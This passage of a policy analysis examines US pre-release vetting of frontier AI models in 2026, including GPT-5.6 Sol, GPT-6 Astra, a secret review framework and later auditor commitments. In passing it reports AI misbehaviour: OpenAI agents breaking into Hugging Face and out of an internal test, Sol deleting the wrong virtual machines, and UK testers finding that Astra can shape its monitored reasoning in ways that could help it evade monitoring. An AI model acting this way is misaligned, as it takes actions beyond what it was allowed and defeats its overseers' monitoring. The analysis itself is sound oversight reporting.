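The same delay does more harm when the lead is shorter, however, and Chinese developers were still advancing. The technology investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6 became public. With an open launch, the gap would have been almost three weeks. Customers who wanted to compare the two models therefore had little time to get used to GPT-5.6 first. But Kimi K3's release did not end OpenAI's lead, which lasts until a rival matches GPT-5.6's abilities. Washington's request to OpenAI did not hold back Kimi K3, and the voluntary framework reportedly exempts open models.

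### Reactions outside the United States

Analysts in London were more interested in the government's power to impose the thirteen-day delay than in the delay itself. Chatham House, an international affairs think tank, wrote that American policy was volatile and sent "confusing signals to markets". The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days because of the export-control directive.

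Most of this criticism concerns Anthropic, and some of it doesn't fit OpenAI's case well. Chatham House objected that restricting foreign access shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence everyone relies on. But the British institute had early access to GPT-5.6 and provided the most revealing published test of its safeguards. The preview also excluded most companies, American and foreign, whereas the directive had singled out foreign nationals.

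*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the London defence think tank RUSI, was published before the GPT-5.6 preview in response to the action against Anthropic. It accepts that governments may need to examine powerful models. The EU's AI Office can also demand access, but its powers are set out in a published law, while the American executive order relies on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot check. The essay predicts that countries worried about suddenly losing access will try harder to build their own models or will rely more on open-weight ones, including China's.

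Some governments and companies were already considering alternatives to American models before Washington's vetting of GPT-5.6 gave them another reason to do so. The European Commission had announced a package of measures on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies that included BAE Systems planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. Singapore's national AI programme was building on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The vetting therefore did not cause these efforts, and no published figures show customers abroad leaving OpenAI because of the preview.

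A thirteen-day wait gives a foreign company little reason to switch to a model eight months behind the frontier. Price might persuade it, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The stronger reason to switch is the risk of building a business on an American model and then losing access for months or permanently. As open-weight models get closer to the frontier, companies give up less capability to avoid that risk.

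## Whether later releases followed the same pattern

In court, a precedent is a ruling that later judges have to follow. In a looser sense, officials set a precedent when they do something once and then do it again. An example can matter even if nobody repeats it, because it changes what people expect.

The vetting of GPT-5.6's customers could have created a binding rule, which would have required the next developer of a similar model to hand over its customer list. It could have started a practice, with officials reviewing customers again, or only changed expectations, so that developers began involving the government before being asked. The evidence from July to December 2026 is weakest for a binding rule and strongest for a change in expectations.

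### The framework finished in August

The voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for is the most likely place to find a binding rule. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published shortly before officials briefed companies on Tuesday, reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be right if the final text differed from the draft.

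Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at Tuesday's meeting, including Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The White House has not published the text, so most of what has been reported about its contents comes from people who knew about the briefings.

They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters to itself. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The cyber benchmark and its threshold are classified.

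The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Several offices review it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense if officials are worried about jailbreaks, because its safeguards are close to the ones the public will get. But if officials find a serious weakness, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch. A late review is therefore more likely to cause the kind of delay OpenAI had in June.

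Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. The word probably means government employees, since the order asked for rules on confidentiality and insider risk. If it means the developer's staff, the framework is stricter than customer vetting was, because OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-5.6 throughout the preview.

Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. The exemption is odd in security terms, because developers cannot recall an open model. One practical argument for it is that new abilities usually appear in closed models first, so officials who test those get some warning. Another is that most of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to send them to Washington for review.

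Under the executive order, developers and the government were to choose "trusted partners" together, the provision closest to customer vetting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. The framework may therefore have made the review of OpenAI's list routine, or it may only invite developers to discuss their partners with officials.

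Neither version would legally bind a developer that chose not to take part. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. Three days after the briefing, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that even the companies that attended still wanted to know how to approach the government, how long a review would take and who would have access to their models.

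### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged the difference but refused to publish the framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no security reason in that statement.

Secrecy hurts some developers more than others. Semafor pointed out that companies that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in to a process they had not seen. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. The article's headline described the companies that had read the rules as "the big ones".

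Congress had started asking questions before the framework was in use. The five Democratic senators sent their letter on 3 August, the same day the White House said the work was complete. Their question about records of informal demands is important because the public can request federal documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but that is little help if officials make their demands by telephone and write nothing down. In his August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner wanted Congress to go further and hold hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 rollout. If the current Congress wouldn't, he wrote, the next one should make the hearings a priority.

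The non-profit group Protect Democracy used that Act to request the framework, then sued. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 3 September. Less than two weeks later, the government released 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they were almost entirely redacted and revealed little except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

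The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but it did not produce the framework. In November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The redacted pages had come from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

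De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, published her questions the day after the briefing. She thinks it is reasonable for the government to review frontier models before release, and she asks how it should do so. The table compares her standards with what is publicly known.

| Question | De Mooy's standard | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability and a standard of evidence | Closed-source, state of the art and a security risk; benchmark and threshold classified |
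| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a law | Up to 30 days; nothing on what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | "Trusted partners", with no criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No known procedure |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress, prompt notice of restrictions | No duty to report in the order |

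De Mooy answers the argument for secrecy by pointing to export controls. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger its rules, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning those methods. She thinks officials could publish a similar screen for AI and keep the test questions secret.

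She doesn't think computing power alone would be enough for that screen. A developer can keep its training just under a limit, better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing, and additional training that uses little computing can make a finished model more dangerous. She would combine a simple public threshold with tests of what the model can do, and let officials update the criteria.

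De Mooy's proposal for ending a review would have mattered most to OpenAI in June, when the preview had no fixed end date. Under her standard, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 once the maximum review period ended, unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. Khan's objection to the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint also applies to this proposal, but De Mooy, unlike OpenAI, would let officials extend a restriction if they had legal authority.

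De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. She was probably referring to Anthropic's Mythos 5, because GPT-5.6 was on general sale by then. She called the list "industrial policy without accountability" and warned that researchers and small firms would never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

In October, Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI's next major launch provided a partial answer, because British government testers had examined the model.

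### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best available test of whether officials would repeat the vetting they applied to GPT-5.6. On 6 August, while the model was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a cybersecurity rating of "Critical", one level above Sol's. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and promised to test the model with "relevant government agencies".

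A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. In June, the government had requested a delay.

By 1 September, OpenAI was sure of the rating. Unlike Sol, Astra built a complete attack on a well-defended browser, escaping the sandbox and running commands on the computer. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, although OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the old vulnerabilities in that test during training. On a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, it did much better than Sol and found two that nobody had known about. These results made the argument for giving defenders a head start stronger for Astra than it had been for Sol.

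OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents these limits as the company's own safety decision and mentions no government request. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also describes them as OpenAI's plan.

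The government reviewed the model, Altman confirmed on 2 September, the day before the launch, in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the standard testing process and said the government had asked for no changes.

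| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 9 July 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | High | Critical |
| Government testing before public release | Yes | Yes, according to Altman |
| Changes to the model | "Many changes" during the talks, according to Altman | None requested, according to Brockman |
| Limit on early users | About 20 organisations, for the whole model | A small group of testers, for advanced cyber work only |
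| Who wanted the limit | Two White House offices | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Government review of customers' names | Yes | Not disclosed |

The last row does not rule out that officials saw the list of testers and commented on it. Even if they did, they had much less influence over the launch than in June, because everyone else could use the ordinary version of Astra immediately.

Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6, yet its public launch was less restricted. This conflicts with a source's account in June of officials treating all "models of that caliber" alike. One explanation is that OpenAI had already limited the riskiest uses, so officials had less to ask for. This fits their treatment of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went only to security professionals, and of Mythos 5, which they forced offline on 12 June but let Anthropic offer to selected organisations two weeks later. But the public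 still got Astra itself, and a good enough jailbreak might bring out abilities that OpenAI meant to reserve for the testers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, not counting other safeguards.

Timing may also have helped, though having an agreed procedure probably mattered more than having extra days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after promising to test it with government agencies. If the tests started after that promise, they fitted within the framework's 30 days and could finish before the launch. Officials had also had about a month with GPT-5.6, but they were still testing it when OpenAI wanted to release it, and restricting access to a list of customers controlled the risk in the meantime.

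A less reassuring explanation is that the review was superficial. The LessWrong essay expresses doubt that the people running the government's tests understood what was happening. Brockman's remark is equally consistent with a superficial review and with officials examining strong safeguards and finding nothing to fix.

OpenAI released Astra before the UK AI Security Institute had finished testing it. The institute studied how well Astra could control its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to complete its tests of longer tasks. A licensing authority might have required those results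 before allowing the release.

### Restricted models at other companies

Altman and Brockman were talking about Astra, so their statements don't show what officials asked of Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.2, Google for Gemini 4, or Meta and SpaceX for their models. The statements also don't cover GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to Astra's system card on 22 September.

There are reasons to expect that the government tested some of these models. Anthropic promised earlier access to its most capable models when it settled the dispute over Fable 5. Google DeepMind had a testing agreement with CAISI, and Google and Meta were at the August meeting where companies accepted the framework. But these commitments don't prove that officials tested any particular model, and a company can let officials test a model without showing them a list of customers.

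Limited access itself did spread. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Futurum Group's industry analysts list similar programmes at three companies: OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and Google's programme giving vetted defenders access to the Flash Cyber model. The analysts conclude that developers deliberately keep the products businesses can buy off the shelf a step behind what they know their models can do.

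Anthropic was already choosing who could use Mythos Preview in April, before the government vetted GPT-5.6 Sol's customers. In programmes like Anthropic's, the developer selects the users, which avoids the government role in selection that OpenAI disliked.

### What developers expect

The strongest evidence that GPT-5.6 changed expectations is that, by September, Altman was treating a government review as a normal part of a launch, as his "of course" shows. He also expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improved.

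However, OpenAI had wanted government testing before the June request, and it has not said that it would accept another limit on its customers. Altman's description of the Astra review as a "productive process" is weak evidence that the process improved, because he used almost the same words about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had good reasons besides fear of officials to be cautious with Astra, and they would have applied even if the government had never asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Its safety rules, first published in 2023, required stronger protections for a model at the "Critical" level. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

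A clearer sign came in August, when Axios reported that companies now want to know early whether a model in development will fall under the framework. A developer that expects a review has to plan for it before setting a launch date, so the example can influence companies without binding them. It also affects smaller developers. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Such a company may not need a review today, but it cannot easily tell whether its next model will.

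De Mooy points out that customers such as universities, banks and health systems now know that a government decision can shut off, without warning, a model they depend on. They learned this over the summer, mainly from the shutdown of Fable 5 rather than from the GPT-5.6 preview.

De Mooy also suggests that the government could encourage reviews by letting companies advertise that a model had completed its 30-day security review. If large customers began to insist on the review, a developer that skipped it would lose their business, even though the review was voluntary in law and no official had threatened the developer.

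Conner says a programme is voluntary "in name only" when officials punish companies that refuse and press others to join. The Astra case does not show whether that description still applied in September, because OpenAI agreed to the review, so there was no refusal for officials to punish.

### From customer lists to auditors

In the autumn, the White House turned to voluntary commitments about how companies manage risk. Companies made these commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

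Two weeks later, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some leading AI companies. The paper describes the commitment as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation. The document may be the text of the accord, a part of it or a separate agreement. Londoño called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered. His approval is notable because Cato had considered the summer's informal controls worse than formal licensing.

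On 3 December, the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

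An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures all year, including with models that have no customers yet, whereas the officials who read OpenAI's list decided, or at least advised on, who should have one model during a single two-week period. Audits could help with problems that customer vetting missed, such as Sol deleting the wrong virtual machines inside OpenAI or agents breaking out of an internal test. But they might not give defenders a head start, and an auditor might not notice a suspicious customer unless the audit covered how the company chooses its early users.

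The value of an audit also depends on who pays for it and what happens if the company fails. The companies are hiring the auditors themselves, and the reported terms include no penalty for failing. Unlike the December deadlines, Amodei's November plan would make testing and auditing legal requirements.

The new commitments don't extend customer vetting, since none of their reported terms involves the government reviewing customers' names. They don't formally replace it either. The August framework still provides for trusted partners, and the Commerce Department still has the export-control powers it used against Anthropic. Officials could still ask a company to limit its next launch even if it hired its auditor on time.

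Astra's release was already closer to the new approach than to the one officials used in June. OpenAI limited the riskiest features and picked the testers, while the government examined the model. If officials had a say in that choice of testers, it was probably through the framework's unpublished rules on trusted partners.
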